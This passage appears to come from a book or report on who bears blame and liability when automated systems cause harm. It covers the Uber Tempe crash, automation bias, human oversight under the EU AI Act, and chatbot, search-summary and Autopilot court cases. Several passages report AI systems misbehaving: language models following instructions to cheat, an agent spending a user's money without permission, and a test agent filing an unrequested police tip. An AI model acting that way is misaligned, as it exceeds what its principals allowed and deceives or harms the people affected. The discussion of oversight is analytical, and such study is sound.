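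The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have influenced; and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. Making these changes after the crash does not prove that Uber was negligent not to have them before, but it had previously put two people in each car, so it can hardly have thought that impossible.

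### Who faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). She recommended that the Tempe police investigate Vasquez further, Carrier Management (2019) reported. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Meyer (2019) noted in Fortune.

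Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, an offence with a minimum of a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. This was lenient for a case that began as a homicide, but it still left her with a criminal record, while the company that had designed her job had none.

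### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to a human who had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology from blame "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers in business, puts it. This can happen without anyone planning it.

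Elish presented the idea at a conference in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash. One of her cases was the accident at Three Mile Island, where officials blamed operators whose instruments had misled them. Another was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but after years of relying on automation, they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The system also returned control to them at an especially difficult moment.

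Tempe only partly fits Elish's definition. The Three Mile Island operators were trying to do their jobs, whereas Vasquez was neglecting hers, and with two to four seconds available she had more than nominal control. She deserved some blame, but the way the law distributed blame does fit the crumple zone. Uber's managers made decisions that affected every test drive, including how many people sat in the car, how often anyone checked on them and whether the Volvo's own brakes worked. Blaming Vasquez does not excuse the managers, since several people can each be fully responsible for one death.

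Elish's idea also needs a limit, because an operator can always say that the system set her up to fail, and sometimes this will just be an excuse. A reasonable test is whether an ordinary, conscientious person could have kept up the required attention for a whole shift. The test is hard to apply to Vasquez because she was using her phone, and nobody knows how attentive she would have been without it.

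### From weapons to a general theory

Before Uber started its tests, diplomats were already arguing about what a supervisor must be able to do. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. The US military's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was vaguer. Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" to rule out empty forms of control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued in 2016 that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

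The phrase was popular partly because governments could agree on it without agreeing on what it meant. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it with two conditions, tracking and tracing, which they based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control.

*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If an officer has reason to spare soldiers who are surrendering, the weapon must be able to recognise a surrender and hold its fire. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

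A system could meet both conditions with nobody supervising it at the time, and having a supervisor in the room doesn't guarantee that it meets either. This is an advantage of the theory, because we can use it to assess the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than only whether a supervisor is present.

The Tempe car failed the tracking condition because everyone at Uber had reason not to hit a jaywalker, and the software could not recognise one. One might object that the software did respond to its designers' reasons, since it held back the brakes to reduce false alarms, as they wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that this was not the most relevant reason with a woman in the road, but that answer shows that applying the condition requires moral judgement. Engineers cannot test whether a system tracks the relevant reasons until somebody has decided which reasons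 those are, and people who use the same road may disagree.

Tracing is harder to assess. Vasquez had three weeks of training, the NTSB considered her knowledgeable about the system, and she knew she was there to prevent crashes, so she formally met the condition. But understanding a duty is not enough if few people can perform it, and Uber had done very little to find out whether anyone could. Its engineers understood the braking rule and its supervisors knew about the phones, but the company had no dedicated safety manager whose job was to consider both together. The car relied on a human to be alert just when its design made that least likely. Tracing leads at least as clearly to whoever approved that combination as to the driver.

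### The talks in Geneva

More than a decade of talks has not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In October 2026 a Peruvian ambassador proposed that members negotiate a treaty and finish a draft by 2028 (Magnus Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). That month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

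At the conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will instead draft an "instrument" over 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war cover such weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

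The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the committee had asked states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Sparrow's objection that nobody could answer for the deaths autonomous weapons cause has therefore not led to any binding rule about who must control them.

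### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further for civilian systems, at least on paper. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let the supervisor understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also let the supervisor stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

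Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the developer.

The word "authority" rules out a common kind of crumple zone, in which a junior employee signs off on a system's decisions but would get into trouble for rejecting many of them. But the Act does not specify how many decisions one person may supervise, or how long they should have for each. It also leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation, so it would not have helped Herzberg much.

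Neither article is binding yet. Both were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's digital omnibus package postponed them. For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit, the new date is December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028. Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Meanwhile, companies are adopting systems and habits of supervision that will be harder to change later.

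### Why supervisors miss a machine's mistakes

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right, and half the students also had an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Professionals might do better, since the participants were students in a laboratory with no lives at risk.

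In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists' accuracy. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A program in real use would make fewer mistakes, but research on complacency suggests that they would then be harder to spot.

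A warning or a second operator may not solve the problem. Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues found in 2000 that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a machine's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies on awareness of the bias in general and on checks by two people for biometric matches. In Tempe, a second operator might still have helped by telling Vasquez to put the phone away.

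The evidence is mixed, but a supervisor with independent information and enough time can apparently catch many errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The staff did not know this, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had heard the caller, could look up the family's records, and were deciding one case at a time.

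### Too fast to supervise

Automation usually leaves a supervisor too little time to check each action. Suppose a group of AI agents takes 2,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. She can check 120 an hour, or 6%. Even if she makes no mistakes, the other 94% go through unchecked. If her employer asks her to approve all 2,000, she has only 1.8 seconds for each, so her approval doesn't show that she checked them.

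In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that the program identified militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If Abraham's sources were right, the people who approved each strike had little control over it.

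Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He thought such rules could do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to the front-line worker. He rightly wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it. Uber could have used the cameras it already had to test whether its own oversight worked.

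A person can sometimes oversee a machine that works faster than she does by reviewing only some of its actions. Banks do this when they hold unusual card payments for a manual check, and a developer can make an agent stop and ask before the few actions that could do serious harm. If Anthropic's test had required a person to approve any form the model wanted to submit to a public body, somebody would have seen the Philadelphia tip before the police received it. The reviewer can then be responsible for the cases that reach her, but not for the rest. Whoever decided which actions need approval has to justify letting the others through.

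### How people divide the blame

Studies that ask people to assign blame can test whether supervisors often get more than their share. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which two drivers shared control of a car, one driving and the other able to override. Either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, as when the software failed to detect a pedestrian and the human failed to step in, participants put less of the blame on the machine. The Tempe crash was a case of this second kind. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too easy on faulty software, and suggested that governments set safety standards for such cars rather than leave the matter to the courts.

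Despite this result, people are not always lenient towards machines. A year later Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared human drivers with automated cars in situations of varying difficulty. People took the difficulty into account but blamed the automated cars more in every kind of situation. In that study the car was driving alone. People seem to be lenient towards software mainly when a human alongside it has also done something wrong.

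Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people are similarly lenient towards companies. In eight studies, people read about an employer whose hiring process discriminated against women. They were less outraged if an algorithm had made the decisions than if a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced discrimination, so people were not simply biased in favour of companies.

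### Cheating through a machine

Delegating also changes how people behave. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature*. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report it. Another group only had to set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit for the machine, and at most 16% chose full honesty.

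A person who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly miss that this is a lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit leaves the lie to the machine. Some participants may not have been sure what the dial would do, which would make them less dishonest than the figures suggest. But that uncertainty also makes a vague instruction attractive to someone who would rather not know.

In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. When the instructions called for outright cheating, human agents followed them less than half the time, even though they could earn more by complying. The models, which dated from 2024 and earlier, followed them in most cases, though developers can change how readily a model obeys. The most effective safeguard was a specific prohibition on cheating in that task, which is difficult to provide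 for every task in advance. A human subordinate can check the person giving orders by refusing, and that check is lost when a machine that does not refuse takes the subordinate's place.

### Blame given and blame deserved

The experiments on blame cannot establish who deserves it, because they record people's judgments about a short description, and most people may be wrong. A driver who had an unforeseeable seizure would be innocent even if 80% of participants blamed her. The findings might carry more weight for someone who thinks that facts about responsibility depend on our practices of holding people responsible. But those practices include giving reasons, hearing the accused and changing one's mind, and participants do none of this when they rate blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

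The findings can still show that a judgement is unreliable by identifying what influences it. Bigman's participants were right that an algorithm feels no contempt for women, so it makes sense to resent it less than a prejudiced manager. But they were wrong if they concluded that the employer was less responsible, because its duty to test the tool does not depend on whether the tool feels contempt. Awad's participants may likewise have been right to blame the software less, since a car probably cannot deserve blame at all. Their answers are a problem only if they did not shift that blame to the people who made the machine.

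Köbis's experiments bear more directly on whether people deserve blame, because they measure what people do. They suggest that people sometimes give a machine a vague goal so that they can benefit from wrongdoing without explicitly ordering it, which is a reason to blame them.

Studies of blame also help predict what courts will do. If jurors go easier on software whenever a human has also made a mistake, a manufacturer gains some legal protection by putting a person in the driver's seat, even one who cannot realistically keep watch. No jury decided how to divide the blame in Tempe, because prosecutors never charged Uber and Vasquez pleaded guilty before trial.

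## Who has to pay when a machine's decision causes harm?

A criminal court punished only Rafaela Vasquez for the crash in Tempe, but Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family. Companies are easier to hold responsible in civil court than in criminal court, because civil courts mainly decide who should bear a loss, and they can often do that without finding that anyone deserves punishment. What a victim has to prove depends on the kind of claim.

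| Kind of claim | What the claimant must prove | Is human fault needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and harm that resulted from it | Yes |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by an employee or agent in the course of the job | Not the employer's, but usually the employee's |
| Product liability | A defect, and harm that resulted from it | No |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An unusually dangerous activity, and harm that resulted from it | No |

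The simplest approach is to treat the machine's output as the company's own act. A claim for harm then goes ahead much as if a person at the company had written the words or made the decision.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount, but the airline refused it.

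Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out what a customer must prove in a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The company must have owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and the customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt proved all of this, and Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

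Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is Rivers's description of what the argument implied, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own claim. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

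Formally, the claim required the company to have been careless. But Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so there was no evidence of how well anyone had tested it. Rivers found a lack of care mainly because the chatbot was wrong and the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. A company that could show thorough testing might do better. The decision doesn't bind other courts, although lawyers around the world have cited it.

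### Google's summaries in Munich

A German court went further in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. In January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced a summary beginning "Yes". The summary said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

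On May 28, 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. German courts usually hold a search engine liable for what it links to only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to apply that rule because Google's summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They attributed the summary to Google, which had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms.

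Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The judges answered that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that a summary nobody could rely on would be of little use. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that they also worried the publisher would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims.

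The publisher did not have to prove that anyone at Google was at fault, but it had asked for an injunction rather than damages. German law generally requires intent or negligence before a court can award damages, so treating the summary as Google's own statement would not have been enough to make Google pay for lost sales. The judges left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, since the publisher had complained twice.

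Google told The Decoder that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Even if they are, the summary in this case did not reflect that information. Google was preparing an appeal in June, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on the same answer, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That conclusion looks premature, because four days after the Munich judgment a Berlin court rejected trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, on the grounds that users understand the summaries as information from other websites. Grünecker (2026), in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, considers the Berlin approach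 more realistic and fears that treating every answer as the company's own would lead to overly cautious filtering. The Munich and Berlin rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because they involved different kinds of claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter when it hears the Hamm case.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) supports the Munich ruling with an argument about incentives. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes. If it could escape liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its writers even if the AI was worse. Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by more than five trillion searches a year and gets 16,000 wrong summaries a second. This figure overstates the harm, because not every search produces a summary and few of the errors hurt anybody, but it shows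 why Google would not want to be liable for every error.

### Who answers for a tool?

American regulators have taken a similar position on AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that companies are responsible for what their agents do. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), his position is that a company does not make software responsible by giving it the power to act. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He accused companies of describing agents in human terms to shield themselves.

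Ferguson thought existing law should be given a chance before Congress wrote anything new, according to remarks Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Those remarks did not change the law. Under existing law, the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, which makes the law easier to apply to software. But only the FTC can enforce its founding statute, so a consumer who has lost money can't use it to sue.

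The comparison with a tool works for an agent that follows instructions, but less well for the Philadelphia tip, which nobody had requested. It also doesn't settle which company should be responsible when one builds the agent and another uses it. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing software could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson objected on the grounds that other people would be the ones misusing the software, and the FTC withdrew the order in 2025. On Ferguson's view, the deployer will often be responsible, even though the developer knows far more about the agent.

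### An employee who cannot commit a wrong

Under vicarious liability, an older legal rule, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) contrasts this with negligent supervision, where the employer pays for its own fault. Vicarious liability seems well suited to AI agents, since a company that gains from delegating work to them would also pay for the harm they cause.

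Vicarious liability has two requirements that an AI agent does not meet. The first is a second legal person. According to CMS, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement concluded that a user generally cannot be vicariously liable for AI, because the law does not recognise the AI as a person whose acts someone else could answer for. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about American law, in which an AI system can be neither an employee nor an agent. The second requirement is control, and the paper adds that an employer may not have enough of it over a hiring program that has taught itself to discriminate. This argument is weaker, because employers cannot predict everything their staff will do either, and they can switch off a program more easily than they can dismiss a person.

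The other requirement is that a wrong was committed. If a salesman tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident, knowing that it has, he commits fraud and his employer may have to pay. If a sales program makes up the same claim, it is hard to say that it knew the claim was false, and without that knowledge there is no fraud for which the employer could be liable. At a 2023 meeting of computer scientists and lawyers, one participant suggested treating AI as an employee to avoid questions about intent. Another replied that an employee's intentions still help determine whether there was a wrong (*Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, 2023). Negligence raises the same difficulty, because software has no legal duty to be careful.

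In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin want courts to use objective standards, which judge conduct without regard to intentions. A court might ask whether a reasonable employee in the same job would have made the statement that the program made. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a rule modelled on American agency law, which makes a principal liable for wrongs the principal authorised or later approved. The rule would hold specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, but the paper warns that this could leave the specialised work to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety.

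Such rules are possible, but they require judges or legislators to pretend that a machine has committed a wrong. Until they do, some victims may have no claim. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned of harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable" (PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, 2025). *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) calls the wider belief that existing liability law cannot handle AI "technological exceptionalism". The chatbot and search cases give that belief little support where the harm comes from a false statement on a company's own website, but they give less guidance about an agent that acts elsewhere.

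Ordinary users need some protection from a rule that would make them liable for an AI agent's actions as employers are for their employees'. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator had spent someone's money without permission. *Acting with AI* compares such agents to independent contractors, whose clients are usually not liable for how they do the work. On this view, if a user asks an agent to arrange meetings at Davos and it promises a five-figure sponsorship, she would be liable only if she had controlled or knowingly approved the promise. This is fair to the user, but the organiser cannot sue an agent as it could a human contractor, so the developer or deployer would have to be liable instead.

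Agency law works better when the agent is a company, because a company is a legal person and can pay damages. A US court has allowed rejected job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening candidates, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the software itself as the agent, but the software is not a legal person and cannot pay damages.

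### California bars the autonomy defence

A defendant in a negligence case can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an independent event broke the link between its carelessness and the harm. A garage that repairs a car's brakes badly may not have to pay if a vandal later cuts the brake line. Californian lawmakers feared that companies would describe an AI system's decision as such an event. Since January 1, 2026, Civil Code section 1714.46 (commonly called AB 316) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

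The law was a precaution, since no court had yet ruled on the defence. An official analysis, the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), illustrates the law with a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company doesn't test how the software responds to roadworks. A car then speeds up at a closed road and injures a pedestrian. She must still prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury, but the company can't argue in its defence that the AI decided on its own to accelerate.

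The bill's final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a careful company can still win. The text does not support the objection from TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error.

AB 316's weakness may be that a company that cannot argue "the AI did it by itself" can still argue "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", which for a learning machine is nearly the same argument. The law therefore helps most where a person's carelessness is already fairly clear, and does nothing for someone injured by a carefully tested system.

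### Software as a defective product

Product liability concerns the product a company sold rather than the company's conduct. The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission notes in *Liability for defective products*. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Suppose an app uses AI to recommend insulin doses, and a woman with diabetes follows its advice and ends up in hospital.

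She first has to show that the app is a product. Lawyers disagreed about software under the old directive, but the new one includes it by name, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Information is not a product, so a wrong dose in an e-book would not qualify, but an app that calculates a wrong dose probably would. The law is less clear about a chatbot that gives the same bad advice in conversation, and courts will have to decide.

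The directive must also cover her kind of loss. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Only human beings can claim. A hospital stay qualifies, but the price of Moffatt's tickets would not, and neither would damage to the Munich publisher's reputation or missing out on a job because a screening program unfairly rejected the applicant.

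Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of its ability to keep learning after the sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias concluded almost the opposite about the manufacturer of the lift in his example, though he was writing about blame and the directive only concerns payment.

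The patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so lawyers call this a form of strict liability. But "defect" is hard to apply to a system that is usually right. If the app chooses better doses than most doctors but makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 cases, a judge might find it defective because of the error, or might find that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, in which case the patient gets nothing.

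To prove a defect she will probably need the company's records. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, while protecting its trade secrets. The court then applies several presumptions:

- If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.
- It also presumes a defect if the app broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
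- If the app was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the technology is so complex that she would still have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effect, she only has to show that it is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The last one may help claimants most in countries such as Germany, where judges must normally be firmly convinced of a fact before accepting it.

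The company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence for some products. Where it remains, it could excuse developers for the flaws that are hardest to find in a neural network. But they stay liable for defects caused by their updates or by a failure to supply a necessary safety update.

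The directive takes effect through national laws, which governments must pass by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But a patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so she might have to rely on rules that predate smartphones.

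### One third of the fault

A US jury has had to divide fault for a crash between a driver and the company that made his car's software. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

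In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that the driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the system, and that no car could have prevented the crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and set compensation at about $129 million.

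Tesla's share of the compensation = 0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Tesla's total with punitive damages = $42.6 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was negligent. Jurors still put most of the fault on the human, as the experiments by Awad and colleagues would suggest, but McGee had admitted to looking for his phone, so they had good reason to blame him even without a bias. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla did not owe the other $86.4 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if somebody else contributed to the harm, so the victim doesn't lose out if the driver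 has no money. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the compensation from the other person who contributed.

The case also shows why disclosure matters. Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, and the victims' lawyers needed an expert to recover it from the car's computer. A claimant with a smaller case could not have afforded such an expert.

### Liability without fault or defect

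Some activities are so dangerous that courts make people pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution and nothing was defective. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. The claimant must show that the activity is highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, that it is uncommon, and that the danger led to the harm.

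The usual justifications concern who is best placed to bear the loss. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that it should fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. For a flaw in an AI model, this is usually the developer, since the person the model harms may not know it exists. It also seems fair that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it. And a company can buy insurance and spread the cost over its customers, while the loss may ruin a victim. This last argument is weaker for AI than for explosives, because a flaw shared by all copies of a model may lead to thousands of claims at once, which insurers fear most.

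Strict liability also affects how much of an activity people undertake, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. The company that paid for its safety check still imposes an expected loss of 25,000 on other people with each release. If each release earns the company 20,000, it keeps that money under negligence law and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company expects to lose 5,000 on each release, so it will stop unless it can find a safer way.

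The law professor Gabriel Weil wants US courts to treat training and deploying the most capable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Using a chatbot is common, but only a few companies train such systems, so training them might qualify. In a 2024 article, Weil also addressed harms so large that no company could pay for them. A developer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little financial reason to care whether the damage is ten times or a thousand times its wealth. Weil therefore proposed awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where a system nearly caused something much worse, and requiring developers to carry insurance.

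Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion.

expected cost of the disaster = $1 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1,000,000

part the developer expects to pay = $10 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10,000

part nobody pays = $990,000

punitive damages needed in the smaller case = $990,000 × 1,000 = $990 million

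If the smaller accident happened, the developer would pay $1 billion instead of $10 million. This would give it a reason to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to sue it. But nobody knows whether the one-in-a-million figure is right, and any error in it would change the damages by the same proportion. The punitive damages would also be 99 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that a ratio above nine will rarely be constitutional. Weil's reasoning about incentives is strong, but putting it into practice would probably take legislation.

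Other supporters of strict liability would impose it on deployers. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, compares AI systems to farm animals, whose owners often pay for damage regardless of fault. Under this rule, a company could not escape liability by using an open-source model. But a small business that uses somebody else's model can do little about the model's flaws, so another party can often prevent the harm at lower cost.

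The main objection to strict liability is that it deters useful work. If each release in the earlier example also brings 15,000 in benefits to people who don't pay for it, such as patients who gain from published research, society is 10,000 better off with the release. The company would still cancel it, because it would have to pay for all the harm and could not collect all the benefits. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence partly for this reason, since a court deciding what was reasonable can consider benefits to others.

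This is a good objection to a rule covering all AI, but a less convincing reason for victims to bear the cost. A hospital also benefits people who don't pay for it, but it still has to pay its electricity bill. If a system is worth more to the public than its developer can earn from it, a government could subsidise it so that the people it injures don't have to.

### Lawsuits or new rules?

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The directive would still have required fault, but it would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence. In many cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's proven fault had caused the AI's output. The directive could have helped people with losses that the EU's product liability directive doesn't cover, such as those caused by a discriminatory hiring program.

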